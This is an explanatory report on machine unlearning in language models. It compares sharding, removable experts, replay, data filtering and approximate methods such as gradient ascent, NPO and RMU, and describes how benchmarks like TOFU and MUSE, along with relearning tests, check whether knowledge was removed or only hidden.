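When each model in a collection is trained on a separate part of the data, an example can influence only one model, and only after the last checkpoint saved before that model saw it. Retraining the model from that checkpoint without the example is therefore exact unlearning, and it also removes any conclusions the model had drawn from the example. The result matches the same collection of models trained without the example, which differs from a single model trained on all the remaining data.

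With 20 shards, one deletion requires 5% of the computation of a full training run. Dividing each shard into slices reduces this only modestly, because the later steps train on all the slices so far and account for most of the computation. Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that restarting from the affected slice takes, on average, 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the computation needed to retrain the shard, where R is the number of slices per shard. With 50 slices, this lowers the figure from 5% to about 3.4%, and no number of slices can make retraining more than 1.5 times as fast on average. The developer also has to store 1,000 sets of weights, which would fill about 14 terabytes for models with 7 billion weights at two bytes per weight.

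The savings shrink as requests accumulate. Suppose the developer collects K deletions and handles them together. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 1 − 1/S, and escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)ᴷ. Leaving aside slices and the few examples removed, the expected share of a full run is

share = 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

For 20 shards this gives the following costs.

| Deletions handled together | Expected number of shards affected | Share of a full run |
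|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Handling 20 deletions one at a time would take about as much computation as retraining everything once. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, sharding is useful up to about three deletion requests per shard.

They thought real requests would be rare enough, at around one per million examples. However, the formula depends on the number of requests, not their share of the data. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents would produce a thousand requests, which would almost certainly affect all 20 shards. Even a single request might affect all of them. If the 147 documents to which Jha and colleagues traced *Never Gonna Give You Up* were scattered at random, the chance that a given shard contained none of them would be only about 1 in 1,900.

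A developer who can predict which data people will withdraw could put it in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make the system's predictions less fair, since people from groups that a model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw their data.

### Why sharding suits language models badly

Sharding worked well on simple classification tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from a set of purchase records 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of images of digits 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Bourtoule and colleagues attribute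 such losses to too few examples of each category in a shard.

Starting from a model already trained on public images greatly reduced the loss in accuracy. With this starting point and 10 shards, the loss in top-five accuracy on another set of photographs was less than 1 point. But this approach makes only the later data easy to delete. To remove something from the public images, the developer would have to retrain the starting model and everything built on it.

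Language models have to learn many facts that appear in only a few documents, and only one of the 20 models trains on a fact that appears in a single document. Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that the model trained on trial A's report affirms "no drowsiness" with probability 0.90 and the other nineteen affirm it with probability 0.40. Their average is 0.425, so the system has barely learned the result. Conclusions that need two documents are even harder to learn. If the report is in one shard and the only textbook on drugs and driving is in another, no model trains on both. Sharding makes some dependent conclusions easy to retract only because it stops the models from drawing them.

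Combining the outputs is also harder for text. A majority vote works for a choice between a few labels, but *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases*, a 2023 study of models used in database systems, found that it did not suit most of those models' tasks. For count queries, for example, the study added up the models' answers instead. Generating text would require combining the models' probabilities for each next token, which means running all 20 models for every token.

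Work of this kind on language models has focused on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task. Qiu and colleagues attribute this focus to the complex procedures and huge datasets used in initial training. They add that such methods cannot help with a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

### Adapters, merged models and removable experts

Exact removal takes less computation for fine-tuning data because the developer can leave the general model's weights fixed and train only a small set of additional weights, often called an adapter. Qiu and colleagues describe two methods that apply the SISA procedure to these additional weights, so the developer stores and retrains far less. The guarantee of exact removal covers only the fine-tuning data. If the general model had also been trained on trial A, retraining an adapter would not remove the trial's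 influence on the general model.

A developer can also train separate models on separate datasets and merge them by averaging their weights. To withdraw a dataset, the developer recomputes the average without the model trained on it. The removal is exact if the other models never trained on the withdrawn data, but averaging weights can harm performance. In a test by Shi and colleagues with four datasets, the better of two weight averages scored 42.2 across 24 tasks. Averaging the models' output probabilities scored 43.4, and their own design, FlexOlmo, scored 47.8.

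FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. All data owners start from the same public model. Each owner copies that model's expert blocks and trains only the copy and a row of numbers that determines when the router selects it. The public expert and the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, stay fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same fixed parts, the developer can join the experts into one model without pooling the data. To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and its row in the router.

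With public web text and seven other datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, FlexOlmo scored an average of 52.4 on 31 tasks. The model trained only on the public text scored 42.4. A mixture-of-experts model trained on pooled data scored 51.5, about 4 points more than a four-dataset version of FlexOlmo, but needed about twice the computation. When limited to the same computation as FlexOlmo, the pooled model could train on only half the data and scored 46.3. The 4-point loss is modest, given that FlexOlmo's data can be removed. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

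Removing a dataset should not be expected to eliminate every trace of it, since even a model that never trained on the data can reproduce some of it. Shi and colleagues gave their models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether the models could continue the text almost word for word. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents when it included the mathematics expert. The public model, which never trained on that dataset, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation.

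One optional step weakens the guarantee. After joining the experts, the developer can adjust the router on public texts that resemble each owner's data, chosen by a classifier trained on that data. A withdrawn dataset could then still slightly influence how the router treats the other experts, unless the developer repeats the adjustment without that dataset. Skipping this step does little harm to the average score, which was 51.3 without it.

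The larger limitation is that the developer has to know in advance what someone may want to withdraw. Deleting an expert removes a whole dataset, so to remove a single document, the dataset's owner would have to retrain the expert on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the public model needed. Removing a document from the public data would require retraining the public model and then every expert, since all of them started from it. The design would suit a contract with a newspaper, but not a medical paper that a journal retracts years after it entered a general collection of scientific texts.

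### Replaying the run

Exact deletion is also possible for a single model if the developer regularly saves its weights during training and records the order of the batches and the other settings. To remove a document, the developer returns to the last checkpoint before the model first read it and repeats the later steps without it. Repeating the steps recalculates every later gradient, unlike subtracting the document's recorded changes. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes using a saved record of the training run in this way for language models with billions of weights.

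Replay avoids the weak models that sharding produces, but it can take almost as long as a full run. If the model reads each document once, in random order, deleting one document requires repeating half the run on average. Deleting K documents requires restarting before the earliest one, which repeats an expected K/(K + 1) of the run. Twenty deletions therefore require repeating about 95% of the run, compared with 64% with 20 shards. Developers could reduce this share by training last on data that people may withdraw. If all of it were in the last tenth of training, replay would never repeat much more than a tenth of the run. As with FlexOlmo, developers would have to guess correctly which data people will withdraw.

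### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing is meant to make knowledge removable without separate models. During training, the developer marks certain examples, such as all texts about the new drug, and lets their gradients change only a reserved group of weights. Afterwards the developer sets those weights to zero. If the rest of the network has learned to work without them, the model should lose its information about the drug and keep its other abilities.

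This technique does not exactly meet the retraining standard. While the model trains on unmarked texts, the reserved weights still affect its predictions, and therefore the gradients that change all the other weights. The marked texts can thus leave indirect traces outside the reserved group. The rest of the model can also learn the same facts from an unmarked text about the drug, although the reserved weights may take over some of that learning because they already help to predict such texts. The technique is better suited to removing a concept than to deleting one report while keeping another on the same drug.

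### Models that never saw the material

Few people can afford to retrain a large model just to study what a deletion would do. Developers who filter their data before training provide the nearest substitute, because they produce an actual model that was never trained on the removed material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used a second model to readmit some documents in the final stage.

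The researchers tested the models on questions about the removed subjects. They had to allow for guesswork, because choosing the longest answer to each question in the original test gave 46% accuracy. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. They were not noticeably worse on other subjects. They also regained little of the missing knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

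However, the filtered models could still reason with the facts they lacked, so they could answer such questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Retraining without trial A would have a similar limit. If a search tool later returned the retracted report without a retraction notice, the model could again conclude that drivers may take the drug.

A filter can also work on parts of documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical abilities and found that filtering individual tokens damaged those abilities as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Token filtering was more effective in larger models, and in the largest it slowed learning in the medical domain by a factor of 7,000, measured in computation.

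The Chinese company Moonshot reported a much smaller effect in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It initially offered the model only through its own apps and API, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It removed both but kept general coding tasks.

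Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with the security material that Moonshot had removed solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The full training had therefore added 57.2 percentage points, of which 47.7 remained without the security material, so about five-sixths of the improvement did not depend on it.

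One explanation is alternative support. To exploit a flaw, a programmer must read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test ideas about it, and ordinary coding tasks teach all of these skills. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the company did not retrain it from scratch. Kimi K3 may already have learned a good deal about security, and the additional coding practice may have helped the model use that knowledge. Only a full training run without the security material could show how much each explanation contributes.

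In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies, like writing toxic text, that don't require it. The Kimi result suggests that some skills are also hard to filter out, because a model can acquire them from many kinds of data. The finding that a new drug causes no drowsiness is more like precise knowledge. If trial A is its only source, retraining without that trial should remove the finding and the advice to drivers, but the model would still be able to interpret clinical trials.

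Moonshot wanted to limit misuse, so the remaining skill is a problem wherever it came from. In a copyright case, any part of that skill supported by the other data would be harmless.

### Deleting the whole model

Regulators can also require a company to delete the entire model. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from personal data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

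Such an order removes every conclusion that rested on the data, without anyone having to identify them. It also removes everything the model learned from lawful sources. A company that still wanted a model would have to train a new one on the data it was allowed to keep. For a large language model, it would have to pay the full cost of retraining, which sharding, removable experts and replay are meant to avoid.

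## How do approximate unlearning methods change a trained model?

Approximate unlearning avoids most of the cost of retraining by starting from the finished model and changing its weights a little further. The aim is to make it behave like a model retrained without the withdrawn data. Most methods look for weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

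The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at examples it should keep, or merely responds to them differently. The developer sets the balance between the two losses by choosing λ. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training update:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the error on the forget set

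The developer needs only the model and the forget set. The hope is to roughly undo the original training on those examples.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient ascent often ruins the model. The paper used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model trains on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then has to unlearn some of them. TOFU's main score measures how closely the unlearned model's answers resemble those of a model retrained without those authors. When Llama-2 7B had to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent brought it closest to the retrained model at the sixth step, after which it quickly got worse. After longer runs, the model produced gibberish. A developer could stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to do so.

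Gradient ascent does unintended damage partly because most words in a document have little to do with its particular facts. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry says "Hello. My name is" and then his name. Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there mostly damages its ability to use an ordinary English phrase. The report of trial A also states that the drug lowers blood pressure, so gradient ascent on the report trains the model against that claim too, although trial B still supports it.

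### Negative preference optimization

The other part of the trouble is that gradient ascent never runs out of error to add. Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to fix this. They adapted it from a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and kept only the worse ones, which here are the forget set. The loss for one answer is

(2/β) × log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

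where p is the probability that the current model gives the answer, p_ref is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

At the start, p equals p_ref, so W is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, W shrinks towards zero, which weakens the update. When β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

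Suppose the original model gives "drowsiness" a probability of 0.90 after "The drug causes no", and that training can change only the word's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its current probability. Each gradient-ascent update lowers the log-odds by s(1 − p), and each NPO update lowers them by s × W × (1 − p), where s is the step size. With s = 2 and β = 1, the two methods proceed as follows.

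| Updates so far | Gradient ascent: probability | Gradient ascent: next step | NPO: probability | NPO: next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 1.54 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 2.00 | 0.086 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.000000000003 | 2.00 | 0.018 | 0.08 |

Gradient ascent takes its largest steps when the model already gives the word almost no probability. In a real model, the weights behind this word also serve other predictions, so these steps keep disturbing those weights after there is nothing left to forget. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

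Neither method stops at the probability a retrained model would give. In the earlier invented figures, a model retrained without trial A would still affirm "no drowsiness" with probability 0.40. Both methods pass 0.40 on the seventh update and keep going, because neither formula includes the retrained model's probability.

The formulas also do not specify where the probability removed from the target text goes. Triantafillou and colleagues describe research in which models stopped generating the target text after gradient ascent or NPO but still paraphrased its content. In that research, the probability had moved to sentences with a similar meaning.

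### Protecting the rest of the model

Developers usually combine these methods with a retain loss, which takes one of two forms. The first is the ordinary training loss on retained examples. Combining it with gradient ascent gives a method called gradient difference, or GradDiff. The second penalises any difference between the new model's predictions on those examples and the original model's.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that forgot 10% of the TOFU data acceptably while preserving most of the model's usefulness. To their surprise, the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 brought the model closer to the retrained one, but at 5 it moved away again. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the particular facts.

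The second form of retain loss, which penalizes any change in the original model's predictions, can work against retraction. Suppose a retained text raises the question of whether drivers may take the new drug but doesn't answer it. Because of trial A, the original model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". The penalty then makes the unlearned model more likely to keep that answer, although retraining would have removed it.

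Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, traced two weaknesses of NPO to its comparison with the original model. Since W is close to 1 for every example at first, the early updates do much the same damage as gradient ascent. NPO also pushes too hard on passages that the original model barely remembered, and not hard enough on those it knew well. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops p_ref and adjusts for the answer's length in tokens, |y|:

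(2/β) × log(1 + p^(β/|y|))

These methods were tested on MUSE, a benchmark that includes removing news articles from Llama-2 7B. Its scores run from 0 to 100. The last row shows task vectors, which work differently.

| Model | Reproduces withdrawn articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 |
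| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| NPO with retain loss | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 |
| Task vector | 77.4 | 58.8 | 47.9 |

Compared with the retrained model, NPO and SimNPO removed too much of the withdrawn text's wording and too little of its content. They reproduced far less of the text but answered more questions about it. They also lost about 15 points or more on articles they were supposed to keep.

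A method can score well on forgetting and still cause such losses. When SimNPO was used to forget 5% of the TOFU data, the benchmark's statistical test showed almost no difference on the forgotten authors between the resulting model and one retrained without that data (p = 0.99). But on the authors that the model should have remembered, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.54, compared with 0.97 for the retrained model.

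### Subtracting a task vector

A developer can also train a copy of the model on the unwanted material, record how its weights change, and move the original model in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − α × (weights after the extra training − old weights)

The difference in brackets is the task vector, and α sets how much of it to subtract. The method needs examples of the unwanted material but no retain set. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) applied it to GPT-2 Large using toxic online comments, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model remained almost as good at predicting Wikipedia text.

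Later results are less encouraging. In the MUSE test, the model reproduced even more of the withdrawn articles than before. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors could not make Llama-2 7B much less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge. Its explanation is that a task vector includes changes common to many kinds of training. Its method therefore compares the toxic vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models and subtracts only what is specific to the toxic one.

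The method suits a broad behaviour better than a single document. If the model already knows trial A's results, training it on the report again may change quite different weights from those changed the first time.

### Replacing the answer with a generic one

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to give the model something plausible to predict in place of the forgotten content. They worked out what a model that had never read the Harry Potter books might have predicted at each point in the text, as follows:

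1. Train a copy of the model further on the books. The tokens whose scores rise are likely to be specific to the books.
2. Lower the scores of those tokens: generic score = original score − α × max(0, copy's score − original score).
3. Have GPT-4 list names and phrases peculiar to the books, with ordinary substitutes. "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", for example. The list had about 1,500 entries.
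4. Run the original model on the text with these substitutes and combine its predictions with the scores from step 2.
5. Fine-tune the original model to make these generic predictions when it reads the real text.

The unlearning took about one GPU-hour on Llama-2 7B, whose initial training had taken 184,000. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to almost zero. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was 2.3 percentage points, on a set of school science questions. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model generated a description of a British actor, writer and director.

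Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, this method has a target that resembles the retrained model. If an invented name replaced the drug's, the original model would have to guess whether an unfamiliar drug causes drowsiness, and its guess might be close to the desired 0.40. But the invented name would also remove the connection to trial B, so the model would unlearn that the drug lowers blood pressure. Eldan and Russinovich describe their goal as data removal, but their procedure is closer to concept removal. They expect it to work less well on non-fiction and textbooks, which have fewer distinctive names.

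### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts inside the model. As a language model processes a text, each layer passes the next one a list of numbers for every token, called activations. RMU changes the weights so that texts on an unwanted topic produce meaningless activations at one chosen layer:

forget loss = ‖M(x) − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖M(x) − M_orig(x)‖²

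M(x) is the new model's activations on text x, and M_orig(x) is the original model's. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), u is a random direction fixed in advance, and c is a positive number that sets how far to push the activations along u. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) suggests that the method works when c is larger than the size of the original activations on the forget set. The later layers then receive much the same noise for any prompt about the topic.

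The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. An early version pushed the activations towards those of a "novice" instead of in a random direction. It updated only three layers, which saved enough memory to handle models with 34 billion weights.

RMU is a concept removal method because it aims to remove a whole area of hazardous knowledge using limited samples. Its developers took the retained texts from Wikipedia because texts close to the unwanted topic tended to teach the model the hazardous knowledge again. As a result, the retain loss does little to protect harmless knowledge near the topic.

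### Effects on dependent conclusions

The methods ask for different material at deletion time.

| Method | Closer to | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Data removal | The forget set |
| NPO and SimNPO | Unsettled | The forget set and, usually, retained examples; NPO also needs the original model |
| Task vector | Concept removal | Examples of the unwanted material |
| Who's Harry Potter | Concept removal | Texts on the topic and substitutes for its special terms |
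| RMU | Concept removal | Texts on the topic and unrelated texts |

Triantafillou and colleagues regard it as an open question whether NPO is suited to data removal or concept removal. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) similarly criticizes gradient ascent and NPO for not specifying the scope of what the model should forget.

None of these forget losses refers to a conclusion that the forget set does not state. If the developer applies gradient ascent to the report of trial A, what happens to the advice to drivers depends on how the model happens to produce it. For one small step, the effect is approximately

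change in log-probability of the advice ≈ −step size × (g_advice · g_report)

where g_advice and g_report are the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities. Their product is large and positive when raising the probability of one text would also raise that of the other. If the model works out the advice each time from what it knows about drowsiness, the two may overlap a good deal, and the advice will weaken. If it has come to store the advice separately, the overlap may be close to zero. The formula would be the same if the advice had never rested on trial A.

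Even a reworded version of the same claim often survives unlearning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested this with two sets of questions about 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. One set was unlearned, and the model was then tested on both. GradDiff reduced OLMo-3 7B's share of exactly correct answers from 88% to 45% on the unlearned questions, but only from 85% to 78% on the others.

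In Llama-3 8B, forgetting from NPO with a retain loss did carry over to the other set, where correct answers fell from 76% to 13%. However, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also dropped from 65% to 51%, and it lost 18 points on claims from papers that the retracted ones had cited. This looks more like widespread damage than a precise retraction.

### Which methods lead, and at what cost

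Recent comparisons favour SimNPO and RMU. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) ranked eight methods on ten measures and put SimNPO first, but warned that its ranking procedure has limits. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3 8B. RMU best balanced forgetting with keeping general ability. SimNPO was the best of the methods that lower the probability of the forget set, but as a group these did worse than methods that train the model to refuse.

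Models trained with NPO and RMU scored about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but the NPO models did much worse when they had to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems in their own words.

Approximate unlearning does the most unintended damage to knowledge close to the removed topic. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tested models on 100 harmless questions about subjects next to hazardous biology. Zephyr 7B answered 98% of them correctly before RMU and 47% afterwards, while its MMLU score fell by only about one point. On Llama-3 8B, RMU reduced the score on the harmless questions from 100% to 26%, and MMLU from 60% to 40%. SimNPO did similar damage to that model. A language model wrote the questions and no biologist checked them, but a few bad questions are unlikely to explain losses this large. Trial B's finding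 is also close to the removed topic, because it concerns the same drug as the withdrawn report.

RMU's very different effects on the two models also show why rankings are unreliable. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) found that published results depend heavily on how researchers tune each method. RMU is the clearest example because its results can change considerably if researchers choose the wrong layer.

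Most of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so they give little indication of how unlearning would affect the largest models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still calls current solutions immature. In public use, unlearning requests also arrive one after another, and Ren and colleagues list this and the difficulty of scaling up among the obstacles to wider deployment.

Eldan and Russinovich published the weights of their Harry Potter model as a research demonstration. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model for public use, Moonshot filtered the training data instead.

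## How can one tell whether knowledge was removed or only hidden?

When asked who Harry Potter was, Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model described a British actor. That answer alone doesn't show that information about the books was removed from the weights. A further test is to search for the shortest prompt that makes a model generate a given passage. If the prompt is much shorter than the passage, most of the passage must have come from the weights. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier team tried this on the Harry Potter material and found that the ratio of passage length to prompt length was the same as before unlearning.

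Knowledge is hidden if a model no longer gives it in response to ordinary questions but can recover it more easily than a model that never had it. It is removed if this advantage is gone too. A model with hidden knowledge therefore fails the retraining standard, even if all its answers look right.

### Benchmarks with a retrained reference

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that most evaluations rely on indirect measures that do not verify removal, because retraining a large model without the data to be unlearned is so expensive. The benchmarks TOFU and MUSE avoid full retraining by adding this data in a short final stage of training. Researchers can repeat that stage without the data and compare the resulting model with the unlearned one.

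To build TOFU, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of its 200 invented authors, so no model could have read about them before. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. A statistical test then measures "forget quality":

1. For each question about a forgotten author, take a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same form. If the author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might be romance.
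2. Divide the average probability of the wrong answers by the probability of the paraphrase, after adjusting each for its length. This is the truth ratio. It is low if the model still favours the right answer.
3. Calculate the ratios for both the unlearned model and the reference model, which trained only on the retain set.
4. Compare the two lists with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test finds the share of each list that lies below it, and it takes the largest gap between the two shares. The forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution.

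A forget quality below 0.05 indicates that the models differ. Because the test uses a paraphrase, it can detect a model that has only stopped reciting the original wording.

A high p-value is harder to interpret because it depends on the number of questions. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.40 with 40 questions (two authors) but about 0.0000002 with 400 (twenty authors). On the smallest task, a good score may therefore mean only that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. Even so, none of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on that task. On the larger tasks, the models that scored well had become unusable.

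The test also doesn't measure what the model writes when it answers freely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was trained to forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's reply still contained the word "English".

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU "the de facto testbed", and researchers were still using it in October 2026. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) calculates forget quality over all the requests so far, so a method scores lower if knowledge deleted earlier returns. High scores are no longer rare, but SimNPO got its near-perfect score while giving much worse answers about the remaining authors. TOFU therefore also scores usefulness as the harmonic mean of nine measurements, which is low if any one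 is close to zero.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real texts: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It sets six criteria, the first three for data owners and the other three for the developer.

| Criterion | Measurement |
|---|---|
| No memorised wording | Overlap between the model's continuation of a withdrawn passage and the real one |
| No memorised facts | Overlap between the model's answers about the withdrawn texts and the right answers |
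| No privacy leakage | Success of a membership inference attack, compared with the same attack on a retrained model |
| Usefulness | Answers to questions about retained texts |
| Scalability | Usefulness as the forget set grows from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens |
| Sustainability | Usefulness after several requests in a row |

Even the retrained model scores well above zero for wording and facts on the news articles, presumably because some phrases and answers are easy to guess. Lee and colleagues nevertheless count any score below the retrained model's as a success. Gradient ascent, which scores zero on both, therefore passes, as would a model that generated only gibberish.

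The privacy measure can detect this kind of excess. The attack tries to distinguish the withdrawn articles from similar ones that the model was not trained on, using the probabilities the model assigns to each article's least likely words. Its success is measured by AUC, which is 0.5 if the attack does no better than guessing and 0 or 1 if it separates the two groups perfectly.

privacy leakage = 100 × (AUC for unlearned model − AUC for retrained model) / AUC for retrained model

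The original model scored −99.8 because it assigned unusually high probability to the text of the withdrawn articles. After NPO with a retain loss, the score was +105.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. The model now assigned the articles unusually low probability, so an attacker could identify them almost as easily as before.

*GROM* (2026) reports a leakage of only −3.80 on the news articles, while NPO and GradDiff remained above 100. Its combined score on MUSE was 55.93, against 49.81 for SimNPO. However, *EvoMU* (2026) warns that results from the attack used to measure leakage can vary widely with the sample of texts. A single figure near zero is therefore weak evidence of removal.

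Both benchmarks also clearly separate the material to forget from the material to keep. *BLUR* (2025) found that unlearned models fail even on simple questions that combine both kinds of material. In the drug example, such a question might be about the findings of both trials.

### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train the unlearned model on more text and then ask it the same questions again. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used text that was loosely related to the questions but did not contain the answers. In one experiment, GPT-4 graded written answers to questions on hazardous biology and cybersecurity from 1 to 10. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the average grade was 1.27. After further training on general public information, it rose to 6.2, close to the level before unlearning.

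Other methods gave similar results. In the following runs on Zephyr 7B, unlearning changed only an adapter.

| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| GradDiff | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

Another experiment made Phi-1.5, a small model, unlearn ten authors from TOFU, then trained it on text that named only one book by each. The model began to generate the titles of their other books again. After unlearning, it had replaced *Le Petit Sultan* with "Tensor Law", but after the further training it generated the exact title. More than 70% of such attempts succeeded when unlearning had been brief, and fewer did when it had gone on for longer.

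Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning lowers the probability of each word but leaves the associations between words intact. To test this, they trained Llama-2 7B on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never generated the pair. They then trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model never generated the pair if it had originally occurred once, but if it had occurred seven times, the model generated it in every test after the longest training. An article that mentions the new drug could similarly revive "no drowsiness" without stating it.

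Recovery is not always possible. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish reversible forgetting, where brief further training restores the model's performance, from irreversible forgetting, where it does not. They applied a hundred successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy under gradient ascent with two step sizes, the larger six times the smaller.

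| | Forget set, small steps | Retain set, small steps | Forget set, large steps | Retain set, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9 | 65.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| After unlearning | 9.1 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After further training | 80.0 | 65.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

Almost all the forgotten knowledge came back when the unlearning steps were small. Almost none of it came back after large steps, but the model had also lost everything it was supposed to keep. In the main results for Yi-6B, none of the six methods produced the useful outcome, an irreversible loss on the forget set alone.

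Xu and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations, which kept much of their structure when forgetting was reversible and changed far more when it was not. This supports the idea that the knowledge was still there in the reversible cases, but the evidence is not specific to the forget set. Accuracy on the retained texts also collapsed and recovered, so part of what returned was probably the model's general ability to predict text.

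### Can the test itself teach the answer?

If knowledge returns after further training, the model may have learned it again. In the runs where Xu and colleagues made only one unlearning request, they did the further training on the withdrawn texts themselves. Any model could learn from those texts, even one that had lost the knowledge.

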